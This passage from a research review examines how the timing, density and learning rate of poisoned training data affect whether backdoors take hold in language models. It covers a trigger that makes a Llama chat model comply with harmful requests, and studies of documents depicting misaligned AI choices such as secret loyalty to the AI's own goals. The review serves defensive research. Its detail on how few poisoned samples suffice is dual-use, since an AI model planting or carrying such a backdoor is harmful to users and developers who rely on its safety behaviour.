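Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. These mistaken switches largely disappeared during the clean steps, faster than the backdoor itself did. Souly and colleagues point out that this makes an older backdoor harder to detect. A developer testing for odd reactions to unusual strings may get a clearer signal from a checkpoint saved soon after the poisoning than from the finished model.

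### Many poisoned documents in one batch

The mixture experiments also varied the density of the poison. Poisoned sequences made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and these batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Another set of 300-step runs varied the overall share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, or from about 300 to about 15,000 poisoned sequences.

Across these runs, the ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned sequences the model had seen, regardless of their share of the data. However, when each poisoned batch contained more poison, the model needed more poisoned sequences in total to reach the same ASR. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that packing the same documents into fewer batches provides fewer updates. They did not test this explanation separately.

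If they are right, the checkpoint experiment used its poison very inefficiently. Its four full batches contained 4,096 poisoned sequences, about sixteen times the 250 documents that were enough in the scattered runs. The two experiments used different backdoors and models, so this ratio doesn't measure how much less effective poison becomes when it is packed into full batches. But the gap does mean that the checkpoint experiment can't provide a realistic estimate of how many poisoned sequences an attack needs at any stage of training.

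The packing effect should matter little in an ordinary late stage. In the OLMo 2 1B mid-training that Banaei and colleagues repeated, 250 poisoned documents scattered over 23,852 updates would average one every 95 updates, so hardly any would share a batch. Souly and colleagues likewise expect the poisoned documents in realistic attacks to be too sparse for the effect to appear.

In a fully poisoned batch, the new gradient comes entirely from poisoned sequences. A real attack is sparser, and when a poisoned document is alone in its batch, clean text dominates the update. The learning rate may matter more under those conditions than it did in the checkpoint experiment.

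### The missing comparison

Souly and colleagues measured the attack success rate immediately after the poisoned batches, so their comparison of the three checkpoints shows only how well the model learned the attack, not how long the attack lasted. They followed only the copy poisoned latest in pretraining to the end of the run. They trained the copy poisoned at the midpoint for 3,000 clean steps, about 4% of the steps remaining at that point, and they report no clean training for the copy poisoned from step 35,000.

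If they had trained all three copies to the end of the run at the original learning rates, the summed learning rate after poisoning would have been about 450 times as large for the early copy as for the late one.

If all three copies acquire the backdoor about equally well and the early ones then lose more of it, late poison should leave the strongest backdoor in the finished model. That seems the more likely outcome for a schedule like Pythia's, and it would mean that N(p) falls towards the end of the run. But the difference could be small if the backdoor in the early copies fades to a certain level and then hardly fades further, as Lesci and colleagues saw with ordinary text in the same family of models.

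The outcome is harder to predict when the learning rate anneals to zero, because the model would train on the last documents at learning rates far below any that Souly and colleagues tried on Pythia. N(p) could fall for most of the run and then rise steeply just before the end.

The experiment also left out the first quarter of training. Wang and colleagues found that the earliest batches have an unusually large influence on a model's general predictions, so we can't assume the flat result from step 35,000 onwards also holds during warmup.

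### Gaperon: backdoors in models trained on trillions of tokens

Since then, two groups have deliberately poisoned models and released them for research. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 3, 4 and 2 trillion tokens respectively. The team planted two harmless backdoors, one that switches the output from English to French and another that switches it to German. Each backdoor used 25,600 poisoned samples, and each sample appeared once, somewhere in the training run. Some of the researchers behind the Pythia experiments supplied the poisoned data.

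In the finished models, the triggers worked nearly every time:

| Model | French trigger | German trigger | Learning rate at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% | 3×10⁻⁵ |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% | 3×10⁻⁵ |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% | zero |

The 24B model had the highest ASR and was the only one whose learning rate fell to zero. It was also the largest model and trained on the fewest tokens, so its higher ASR can't be attributed to the schedule. The decay covered the last 100 billion tokens, a twentieth of the run. If the poisoned samples were spread evenly, only about 1,280 of the 25,600 for each trigger fell within the decay, and the model had already seen the rest. The result is evidence that a backdoor planted throughout pretraining can survive annealing to zero, at least with about a hundred times as many samples per trigger as the 250 documents in the gibberish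 experiments, but it doesn't show how much the samples in the decay contributed.

Godey and colleagues spread the samples out partly so that researchers could study how the backdoors develop during training, but they report the ASR only for the trained models. Measuring it at intermediate checkpoints would show how many samples each model needed before the trigger worked. It would not separate the effects of early and late samples, because each checkpoint has been trained on all the samples before it.

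A later study of the Gaperon models suggests why the amount of earlier clean text made no difference in Pythia. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect. Attention heads are the parts of the model that pass information from one position in the text to another. They ran the model on text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then used the same method to find the heads that carry the language of ordinary French or German text.

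For each model and language, the two lists shared between three and six of their ten most important heads, whereas chance would give almost none. So the backdoor seems to work largely through parts that the model already uses to choose its output language.

If this is also true of Pythia, the model had little new to learn from the poison. After 73 billion tokens it could probably already write some German, and four batches were enough to connect the trigger to that ability. This would explain why later checkpoints learned the backdoor no faster. It would also make very early poison less effective, because the model would not yet have the ability the backdoor relies on. Lasnier and colleagues examined only finished models, so their results don't show when the connection forms. They also don't show whether more harmful backdoors reuse existing parts of the model in the same way.

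### "Train Once, Answer All": ten experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) carried out ten experiments in a single training run, retraining the smallest OLMo 2 model (1.5 billion parameters) on 210 billion tokens. In one, they planted two backdoors. The poisoned data for the first, which makes the model repeat its prompt, made up 0.1% of the training data. The poisoned data for the second, which makes the model produce gibberish, made up 0.01%, or about 21 million tokens, roughly fifty times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The learning rate was almost constant for 90,000 steps and then fell linearly to zero over the last 10,000.

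Both backdoors worked in the finished model. The poison was again spread evenly over the run, including the decay, and Bordt and Pawelczyk did not compare poison from different parts of the run. But three of their other experiments varied position in the run or followed individual batches over time.

In the first experiment, researchers added small random disturbances to the model's internal representation of some training sequences every 1,000 steps. They recorded each disturbance and later tested whether the model still carried a statistical trace of it. Later disturbances were easier to detect. Since the learning rate hardly changed before step 90,000, most of this advantage probably came from better retention. The detailed results come from an intermediate checkpoint, so they don't show how a disturbance during the final decay would compare. A detectable trace is also a much weaker effect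 than a working backdoor.

The second experiment replaced whole batches at known steps with other ordinary text. The model's loss on such a batch dropped sharply after it trained on the batch, then rose back to about the level of a model that had never seen it. The loss was lowest about 25 steps after the batch, which Bordt and Pawelczyk attribute to momentum, the optimiser's averaging of recent gradients. Souly and colleagues measured the ASR in Pythia within ten steps of the first poisoned batch. If backdoors behave the same way, those early measurements may understate what the model had learned, though this would probably be true at all three checkpoints.

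In the third, the researchers inserted benchmark questions with their answers, repeating some up to 144 times. They spread one group over the whole run, and 144 repetitions raised accuracy on those questions by 19 percentage points. Another group appeared only between roughly 30 and 60 billion tokens. By the end of the run, most of the benefit from this early group had disappeared, though questions repeated 144 times kept a small, statistically significant advantage.

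After seeing the early questions, the model trained on about 150 billion more tokens, most of them at a high learning rate. No one has yet tested whether an early backdoor survives that much training under those conditions. A model may forget benchmark answers more easily than a backdoor, since ordinary web text covers the same subjects. But if a backdoor faded to a similar degree, the ASRs that were equal at Pythia's three checkpoints would be very unequal by the end of training.

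## Poison at the start or the end of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining, so researchers can repeat a poisoning experiment many times and change one thing at a time. Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to vary the position of the poison and the learning rate separately.

The fine-tuning experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. The backdoor made it comply when a trigger followed the request. Each run mixed harmless instruction data with poisoned examples. For every poisoned example, the data also included a harmful question with no trigger, answered with a refusal. Training used each example once, in batches of 32. The reported results are medians of five runs.

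### Three positions, two schedules

The poisoned examples were shuffled through the whole run, grouped at the start, or grouped at the end. The refusals were grouped with them, so 20 poisoned examples and 20 refusals formed a block of 40.

With a constant learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, spreading the poison evenly worked best. Poison at the end was about as effective with about 100 or more samples, but failed with 20. Poison at the start was mostly ineffective. When the learning rate fell linearly from the same starting value, evenly spread poison worked about as well as before, and poison at the start still mostly failed. Poison at the end also failed, which Souly and colleagues attribute to the small learning rate at that point. They saw similar patterns in runs of 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

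The size of the drop depends on how much of the run the block fills. The table assumes that the learning rate falls to zero.

| Examples in the run | Poisoned samples | Updates that include the block | Average learning rate for a block at the end, as a share of the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 7 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 7 | 1% |

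This is the most direct evidence that learning-rate decay can protect a model from late poison. Only the schedule changed, while the model, the kind of poison and its position stayed the same. With decay, the harmless data also changed the model less before the poison arrived. If Souly and colleagues are right that harmless fine-tuning makes a later backdoor harder to plant, this should have made the backdoor easier to plant.

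Placing poison at the end of fine-tuning tests only whether the model learns the poisoned behavior, because no training follows, while placing it at the start also tests whether the model retains that behavior. Retention seems to be the weak point, since further training on harmless data lowered the ASR to nearly zero after 100,000 examples, regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had seen. (The paper equates this with 32,000 steps, but 100,000 examples in batches of 32 make 3,125.) The linear schedule roughly halves the summed learning rate of the clean training after an early block, but even that didn't make early poison effective.

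### How the learning rate changes the number needed

Souly and colleagues also tried several constant learning rates on Llama, with the poison spread through 10,000 examples. They could reach a high attack success rate (ASR) at a range of learning rates, but lower learning rates required more poisoned samples.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface to plant a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German. Each run used 1,000 examples in batches of one, with up to 180 of them poisoned, and the researchers varied the learning rate multiplier. At a multiplier of 16, 20 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, compared with 90 at a multiplier of 1.

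So a sixteenfold cut in the learning rate raised the required number 4.5 times. If each sample's effect were simply proportional to the learning rate, the number would have risen sixteenfold. The two endpoints fit a rule in which the number grows roughly as the inverse square root of the rate:

N ∝ η^(−0.54)

At a learning-rate multiplier of 2, the rule predicts about 62 poisoned samples. In separate runs at that setting, with 1,000 to 100,000 training examples, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, so the rule fits reasonably well. At a hundredth of the learning rate, it would require about 12 times as many poisoned samples, but that is far outside the tested range. OpenAI also doesn't publish how its fine-tuning works, so these runs may have trained only a small set of added parameters.

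The sweeps scatter poison among clean examples and test only the finished model, so their results reflect both how readily the model learns the poisoned behavior and, to some extent, how well it retains it. They also conflict with the Pythia result, in which raising the learning rate nearly ninefold didn't reduce the number of poisoned batches needed, although the rule above predicts a drop to about a third. But Pythia needed only four poisoned updates at the lower rate, which left little room for a reduction, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo needed between 20 and 90.

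### The puzzle of the 20 samples

Souly and colleagues found that, at the constant learning rate, 20 poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. They don't explain this result. One would expect the opposite, because no clean training follows to weaken a backdoor planted at the end.

They reason that the harmless data must be responsible. It makes the backdoor too hard to learn from 20 samples when it comes first, but doesn't completely remove what the model has learned when it comes afterwards. As evidence, they note that late poison needed fewer samples after a run of 1,000 examples than after one of 10,000. They call this path dependence, meaning that the effect of data depends on what the model trained on before, and they don't have a good explanation for it.

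This seems to conflict with the same paper's captions, which call early poison "mostly ineffective". Both statements can be true if 20 early samples leave only a partial backdoor. Early poison would then work better than late poison at 20 samples but worse at 100. The remark that harmless training did not "completely remove" the backdoor supports this reading. But this reading also makes the result less puzzling, since the contrast at 20 samples would be between a weak backdoor and almost none.

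Chance could account for some of the difference between poisoning at the start and at the end. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an agent misuse its tools, again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share, this time in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. Near the threshold, though, the random seed determined whether the backdoor worked. The choice of examples also matters. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), poisoned sets of the same size gave success rates from 3% to 80%. If 20 poisoned samples had an even chance of working in any single run, wherever they were placed, the medians of five runs at each position would still show success at the start and failure at the end a quarter of the time.

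If the difference is real, the optimiser is one possible cause. AdamW averages recent gradients, so each gradient takes effect over many steps, and training ends before a gradient from the last step has had more than a small part of its effect. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculates the weight of each gradient in a 16-step window when the parameters are read at the end of the window. With the usual averaging constant of 0.9, the first gradient has a weight of 0.815 and the last only 0.100.

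A late block of 20 poisoned samples occupies only the last two updates. If the Llama runs used AdamW with this constant, those two gradients had weights of about 0.19 and 0.10, so each had less than a fifth of the effect it would have had if training had continued. A block of 100 fills seven updates, and the earliest has more than half of its full effect. Gradients at the start of a run get extra weight instead, because AdamW scales up its averages while they contain few gradients. Sweeney's formula gives the first gradient a weight of about 3, but this is only a rough estimate because the formula assumes that the optimiser's rescaling of gradients has stabilised. No one has tested this explanation on poisoned data, and it doesn't account for the difference between 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

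Another possible cause is that the harmless data made the model more inclined to refuse. Souly and colleagues tested this tendency with 100 harmless questions that sound harmful. The original Llama model refused 6% of them, and a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison refused 29%. If training on more harmless data strengthens this tendency, late poison would have to overcome more resistance after 10,000 examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues don't make this connection, and they report refusal rates for only one model of each kind.

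### What the order of training leaves behind

Some path dependence is unavoidable, even for plain gradient descent. Suppose a model takes one step on data A and then one on data B. The first step has already moved the parameters, so the gradient on B is slightly different from what it would have been at the start. Reversing the order changes the gradient on A instead. To a close approximation, as *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) proves, the two final models differ by

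θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where g is the gradient on each kind of data at the starting point and H is the matrix of curvatures. Halving the learning rate cuts this difference to a quarter. With AdamW, halving the rate only halves the difference, because the optimiser's running averages weight gradients by their position. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 25 random orders for each data mixture, Sweeney found that the variation in loss due to order rose 3.8 times when the learning rate rose fourfold.

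The effect of training order can be visible in the weights. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, trained pairs of models on the same two sources in opposite orders, taking one small step on each source. The formula above predicts the direction in which the two models should differ, and comparing them along that direction correctly identified the order each was trained in for 92% of cases. This trace faded with further training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found a trace of training order in activations, also found it in Llama-3.1-8B when they trained only a small set of added parameters.

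None of this shows that order affects how easily a model learns a backdoor later. The closest evidence comes from Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They gave copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model different final stretches of pretraining, each 500 million tokens long. One copy trained on web text and another on safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All copies then received the same instruction and preference training.

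After instruction training, the two copies refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had ended on web text and by 24.0 in the one that had ended on safety text. The protection appeared only when the safety text came last. Earlier data had changed how the models responded to later training, although tests before that training showed almost no difference. Harmless fine-tuning may have changed Llama in a similarly hidden way. But in Lu and colleagues' experiment, the effect fell almost to zero when the final stretch was only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training.

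### Why spreading may help

In the Llama experiments, spreading the poison throughout fine-tuning worked better than concentrating it at the start or the end. One possible reason is that scattered samples affect more updates. In a run of 10,000 examples, a block of 20 poisoned samples contributes to two updates, while 20 scattered samples contribute to nearly 20. This fits the suggestion from the Pythia experiments that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn a backdoor.

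A second reason may be the clean data mixed in with the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean examples of the same task and format can make a backdoor easier to learn. In their main experiment, a model that had been told to answer in German wrote lists of numbers in response to prompts that contained a trigger name. The lists contained no German, but models can pick up one another's traits from such data. A copy of the original model trained on only 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, in response to prompts without the name, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts with the trigger and none without it.

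The extra training steps weren't the cause, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. The result also held for images. An image classifier mislabelled 9.8% of marked digits from classes it had never seen poisoned when it trained without the contrasting clean images, and 60.5% when it trained with them.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the training data can't show which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone does not. The share of the behaviour that the trigger then brings out is

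L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q is how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the pull towards the original model's behaviour, and a is much smaller because the task is a far more prominent feature than the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76. Adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03.

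The last figure makes this idea hard to apply to the Llama experiments. The contrasting examples in those experiments are refusals to harmful questions without the trigger, and they accompanied the poison in every placement, so spreading the poison only mixed it with harmless instruction data. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, general instruction data on its own produced no backdoor in two settings and a weaker one in a third. The benefit also shrank again when batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. In a run of 10,000 examples, 20 scattered samples average one in every 16 batches. Contrast from clean data could still contribute to the advantage of spreading, but the number of updates looks like the better explanation.

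Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing ordinary web text into the final stage of training improved models' loss on new target text, such as mathematics or instructions. The models had 150 million parameters and were trained on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million were distinct target text. The gain for instructions was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much instruction data in fine-tuning and 2.06 times as much in mid-training. Kotha and Liang suspect that the web text reduces both the jump in loss at the start of fine-tuning and overfitting to a small sample. Moving some of the mathematics or instruction data into the earlier stage helped further, but moving code did not.

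If spreading out poisoned documents makes them more effective for any of these reasons, tests with concentrated blocks overstate how many documents an attacker needs. A better test of N(p) would scatter poisoned documents within a late window and compare their effect with that of the same number scattered within an early window.

### How far fine-tuning stands in for annealing

A fine-tuning run of 10,000 examples has 313 updates, whereas the OLMo 2 1B mid-training described earlier has 23,852. The late blocks in the Llama experiments filled the last 0.4% to 2% of those runs, so they correspond to the very end of annealing. If 250 poisoned documents were placed at random in the OLMo 2 stage, only about five would fall in its last 2%, and the model would train on most of the others at a much higher learning rate. The failure of late poison under the linear schedule is good evidence that the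 end of a decay to zero is safe, but it is little evidence about the beginning or middle of such a stage.

Annealing data are also more varied than fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on one kind of instruction data pushes a model in a fairly consistent direction, which may be why it erased early poison and hindered late poison. The order of data within a mid-training stage seems to matter little for ordinary learning. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, three runs of 21 billion tokens that differed mainly in the order of their mathematics data ended with losses of 1.3826, 1.3828 and 1.3830. A backdoor near its threshold could be more sensitive to order than the average loss is.

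The biggest difference from annealing is the starting point. The Llama model had already finished post-training, so it could follow instructions, and the poison had to overcome its refusals. Base models rarely refuse. Fine-tuning also usually starts with an empty optimiser state and a newly raised learning rate, while annealing normally carries over the optimiser state and learning rate from the main run.

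Kotha and Liang measured how much such differences can matter by comparing separate fine-tuning with a single warmup-stable-decay run that kept the optimiser's state and put the same target data at the end. The single run used the data 2.77 times as efficiently for instructions, 6.37 times for mathematics and 9.92 times for code. If poison behaves like this target data, an attack during annealing would need fewer poisoned samples than one during fine-tuning. But these factors can't be converted into numbers of poisoned documents, because the target text was repeated many times and they measured loss on new text of the same kind.

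Their experiments do support carrying over the main result about the learning rate. When the mathematics data came at the end, the model used it 28 times as efficiently with a decay over the last 10% of the run as with a decay over nearly the whole run. The data filled about the last 3% of training, where the learning rate averaged about 16% of its peak under the short decay and less than 2% under the long one. Late data lost much of its effect when the update steps became very small, as late poison did in Llama.

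## Documents about AI behaviour added early or late

The backdoor experiments do not show whether a small number of documents added late can have as much effect as a larger number spread throughout pretraining. Tice and colleagues compared these approaches, but used text meant to change a model's general behaviour, without a trigger. They added documents in which AI systems behave well or badly, then tested whether the finished models chose to act the same way.

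### The documents and the test

The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question puts the model in a situation and offers two actions, one that a responsible developer would want and one that is misaligned, meaning it serves the AI's own survival, power or goals at people's expense. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, so guessing gives about 50%. Tice and colleagues averaged the score over eight versions of the prompt, including both orders of the answers.

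Other language models wrote documents about AIs in situations similar to those in the 2,671 questions based on articles and transcripts. The documents were invented news stories, research papers, lectures and film plots. For each question, about 2,800 documents show the AI behaving well and about 2,800 show it behaving badly. The models wrote none for the 1,503 textbook questions, which test whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the documents.

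With the 6.9-billion-parameter models described earlier, Tice and colleagues tried three placements for each kind of document:

- Throughout: 5 billion tokens during pretraining and 0.5 billion during mid-training, about 1% of the text in each stage.
- Mid-training only: the same 0.5 billion tokens during mid-training, with none before.
- Continued pretraining only: 0.5 billion tokens after mid-training, mixed with an equal amount of text from the mid-training data. This stage lasted only about 240 steps.

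In continued pretraining, as in mid-training, the learning rate rose to 2.25×10⁻⁴ and then fell to zero. Every model then received the same post-training, which consisted of two passes over 2.15 million conversations followed by preference training.

### The rates before and after post-training

The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the article-based questions. The post-training figures are for questions asked without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer can put before a conversation).

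| Placement | Synthetic tokens | Good behaviour, base model | Good behaviour, after post-training | Bad behaviour, base model | Bad behaviour, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added documents | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

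Smaller doses of documents added late changed the base models' behaviour most, for better or worse. The pattern was the same on the textbook questions, where documents about bad behaviour raised the rate of bad behaviour from 39.6% to 67.9% when they came last, but only to 40.1% when they were spread throughout training.

Post-training made the ranking of the three placements less clear for good behaviour. The dose in continued pretraining did nearly as well as one eleven times as large, and the two were level at 9.4% and 9.3% when a system prompt asked the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Mid-training alone did worst. It came last on the article-based questions under all four system-prompt settings, including when Tice and colleagues ran the three placements on data from which they had removed most text about AI. If later placement were always better, mid-training alone would have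 come second.

The documents about bad behaviour are the closer parallel to poison, and the models given them at different stages still differed clearly after post-training. Both late placements left the model about 10 points more misaligned than a model without added documents, while a much larger dose spread throughout training left it 8 points less misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to undesirable behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

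Almost no other training followed the documents added last, in continued pretraining, so the base model's rate for that placement reflects how much it learned from them. The rates after post-training also reflect how much the models retained. Compared with the model without added documents, good-behaviour documents in continued pretraining lowered the base model's rate by 43.8 points, and 19.7 points of that reduction (45%) remained after post-training. For documents added throughout, 21.7 of 35.5 points remained (61%), and for documents added only in mid-training, 10.7 of 38.7 (28%). These shares are rough because the prompts for base and post-trained models differed. The results suggest that the latest documents had the largest immediate effect, but that more of the effect lasted when documents were spread throughout.

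The effects that survived post-training seem to have been stable. When Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python conversations and multiple-choice questions, the rates stayed close to their post-training levels. An earlier write-up by Tice and colleagues, however, had reported that models drifted back towards their mid-training rates.

### More documents with less effect

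The base model trained with documents throughout moved less than the one with documents only in mid-training. The gap is 3 points for good behaviour, which could easily be chance, but 16 for bad behaviour. Both models had the same synthetic text in mid-training, and the first also had ten times as much before that. If it had forgotten the early documents, the two models should have ended up about equal, and if it had kept anything from them, it should have moved further.

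One possible reason is that the model had already learned to predict such documents before mid-training began. Text that a model predicts well produces small gradients, so another half a billion tokens of it would change this model less than a model that had never seen any. That would explain a weak response to the late documents, but not why the effect of the early ones is also missing.

Tice and colleagues tested the models every 2,000 steps of mid-training. The model trained throughout on documents about AI behaving badly became substantially less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps, even though these documents made up the same share of its data as before mid-training. The researchers found no obvious error in the setup that would explain this surprising result.

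In most of the models, the rate came close to its final value early in mid-training. The first 2,000 steps contain only about 84 million tokens of synthetic text, so a much smaller dose might have worked as well. If every dose was well past the point where more text helps, the comparison can't show how few documents an attacker would need, whether they were added early or late.

### What else differed between the runs

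Tice and colleagues trained one model for each condition, at about 20,000 GPU-hours each, and their error bars cover only variation between prompts. The models with late documents and the model without documents shared a pretrained checkpoint from the Deep Ignorance project on data filtering, while the models with documents throughout were new runs with the data in a different order. After post-training, the new run with good-behaviour documents also did worse on tests unrelated to AI behaviour. It scored 55% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 74% on an easy science exam, while the model without documents scored 66% and 85%. Tice and colleagues mention the reshuffled data as a possible cause.

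The documents also varied in concentration, making up half the text in continued pretraining and about 1% in the other stages. Mid-training and continued pretraining had the same dose and average learning rate (about 1.1×10⁻⁴), so the learning rate can't explain why the base model moved further in continued pretraining. The cause must be the concentration, the lack of later training, or the model's earlier training.

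The learning rate averaged about 1.6×10⁻⁴ for documents spread through the main pretraining run, so the late documents were not trained with larger steps than the early ones. But Tice and colleagues raised the rate again for the late documents, which avoided the very small steps at the end of the original schedule. If they had continued at the final pretraining rate of 1.2×10⁻⁵, each late document would have moved the parameters about a tenth as far. Their result therefore applies to a late stage with a fresh warmup, and is only weak evidence about poison in the last steps of an ordinary anneal.

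The test may favour late documents for a different reason. Mid-training included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the models the format. In the throughout condition, most of the documents came before the model had learned to answer such questions. Late documents came during or after that training, when the model may have been better able to turn what it read into a choice between A and B. The base model without added documents also had the strongest bias towards one answer position. Its result of 44.7%, and the 50.8% for the model with bad-behaviour documents throughout, are close enough to chance that they may partly reflect a poor ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

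The most important missing experiment is one that adds the same amount of synthetic data at different stages. No model received half a billion synthetic tokens early in pretraining and none later, and no model received the full 5.5 billion at the end. In an online discussion, a reader asked Tice and colleagues to give an ordinary pretrained model as many synthetic documents as the model that saw them throughout training. They replied that they were keen to study both the amount and the stage.

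Position in training only partly explains why the late documents worked. In another test, Tice and colleagues added 881 million tokens of classic fiction, rewritten to include friendly AI characters, to mid-training. This lowered the misaligned rate far less than the half a billion tokens written around the test situations did.

### OpenAI's repeat with a reasoning model

In March 2026, a team at OpenAI used the same collection of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*). The team trained two copies of a pretrained model on about 340 million tokens of documents showing either good or bad AI behaviour, with no other text mixed in. A third copy skipped this stage. The team then trained all three to reason, using supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question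 answering. It left out safety training, which could have hidden the documents' effect.

On the two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the same order as in Tice and colleagues' study. The differences were smaller, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had. In more realistic tests, the effect mostly disappeared. The models trained on documents about good and bad behaviour scored similarly on most of the chat tests, and neither differed significantly from the model trained without these documents when results were averaged over the tests in which the model acts as an agent. On one chat test, about concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour.

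This experiment supports the claim that a few hundred million tokens added late can change answers to questions like those in the documents. It also shows that little may carry over to other behaviour after substantial further training. It does not test the effect of timing, because all the documents were added at the same point. OpenAI lists adding them earlier as future work.

### The same text throughout or at the end

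Using matched amounts of text, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for some behaviours in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. They had a language model write short first-person reflections on 51 million of the training documents, judging the content by a constitution, a written list of values the assistant should hold. The reflections average 53 tokens each and total 2.7 billion tokens.

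One model was trained on documents containing the reflections throughout pretraining, another only in the final stage, and a third in both. The final stage started from the checkpoint just before the learning rate began to decay, and the rate then fell linearly from its peak of 2×10⁻⁴ to zero. Unlike in Tice and colleagues' work, the rate was not raised again. All the models then received the same fine-tuning on conversations, so the results reflect both what the models learned from the reflections and how much of it they retained through fine-tuning.

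The early reflections improved the model's values more than the late ones. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model with reflections throughout chose the risky action about 19 percentage points less often than the model with late reflections, which did no better than a model with none. It also scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution. The late reflections worked as well as the early ones, or slightly better, at making the model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests). Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals the model learns in fine-tuning.

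The late reflections barely affected the model's choices in the dilemmas, although the update weights would have predicted a strong effect on every test. With a weight decay of 0.1, the 72,895 steps of the late stage carry about half of the final model's total update weight, and the loss in those steps came only from reflections. When the same reflections were spread throughout training, they made up about 0.55% of the text. This weak effect on the dilemmas is good evidence that large, recent updates are not enough to change every kind of behaviour.

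The two conditions differed in what the model learned to predict as well as in timing. In the throughout condition, it learned to predict both the document and the reflection inside it, while in the late stage it learned to predict only the reflection, with the document as context. In a similar test on a smaller model, Minder and colleagues kept the reflections throughout pretraining but did not train the model to predict the harmful documents around them. That model did hardly better on the constitution than one with no reflections, and resisted jailbreaks slightly better. Late placement produced much the same pattern, so some of the apparent disadvantage of late reflections may come from how the model was trained on them.

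Minder and colleagues' results also depend on scale and later training. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the early model's lead on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. The large lead appeared only when the fine-tuning conversations expressed the same persona as the reflections. Testing the base model alone, or testing after unrelated fine-tuning, could therefore have missed most of the early text's effect. All the finished models lost some of their values after further training on chemistry material, but those with early reflections kept their lead.

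Both this study and the one by Tice and colleagues found that late text could have a strong effect on a narrow test, and that early text could matter more after fine-tuning. Their results differ on combining early and late text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter base models, early documents seemed to weaken the response to late ones. In the 3-billion-parameter models, adding reflections both early and late gave the benefits of each.

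### Starting earlier without stopping

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied only when they introduced safety text. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and added the safety text after 0%, 20% or 60% of the run, or never. The safety text consisted of harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, in some runs, special markers for harmful content. Before the safety text was added, the models trained only on text that had passed a safety filter.

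With ordinary text generation, starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the safest base models and the safest models after instruction training. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting around 20% worked best. But when Sam and colleagues used the markers during generation to discard continuations likely to turn harmful, starting at the beginning usually worked best, because it had taught the models a clearer distinction between safe and harmful text.

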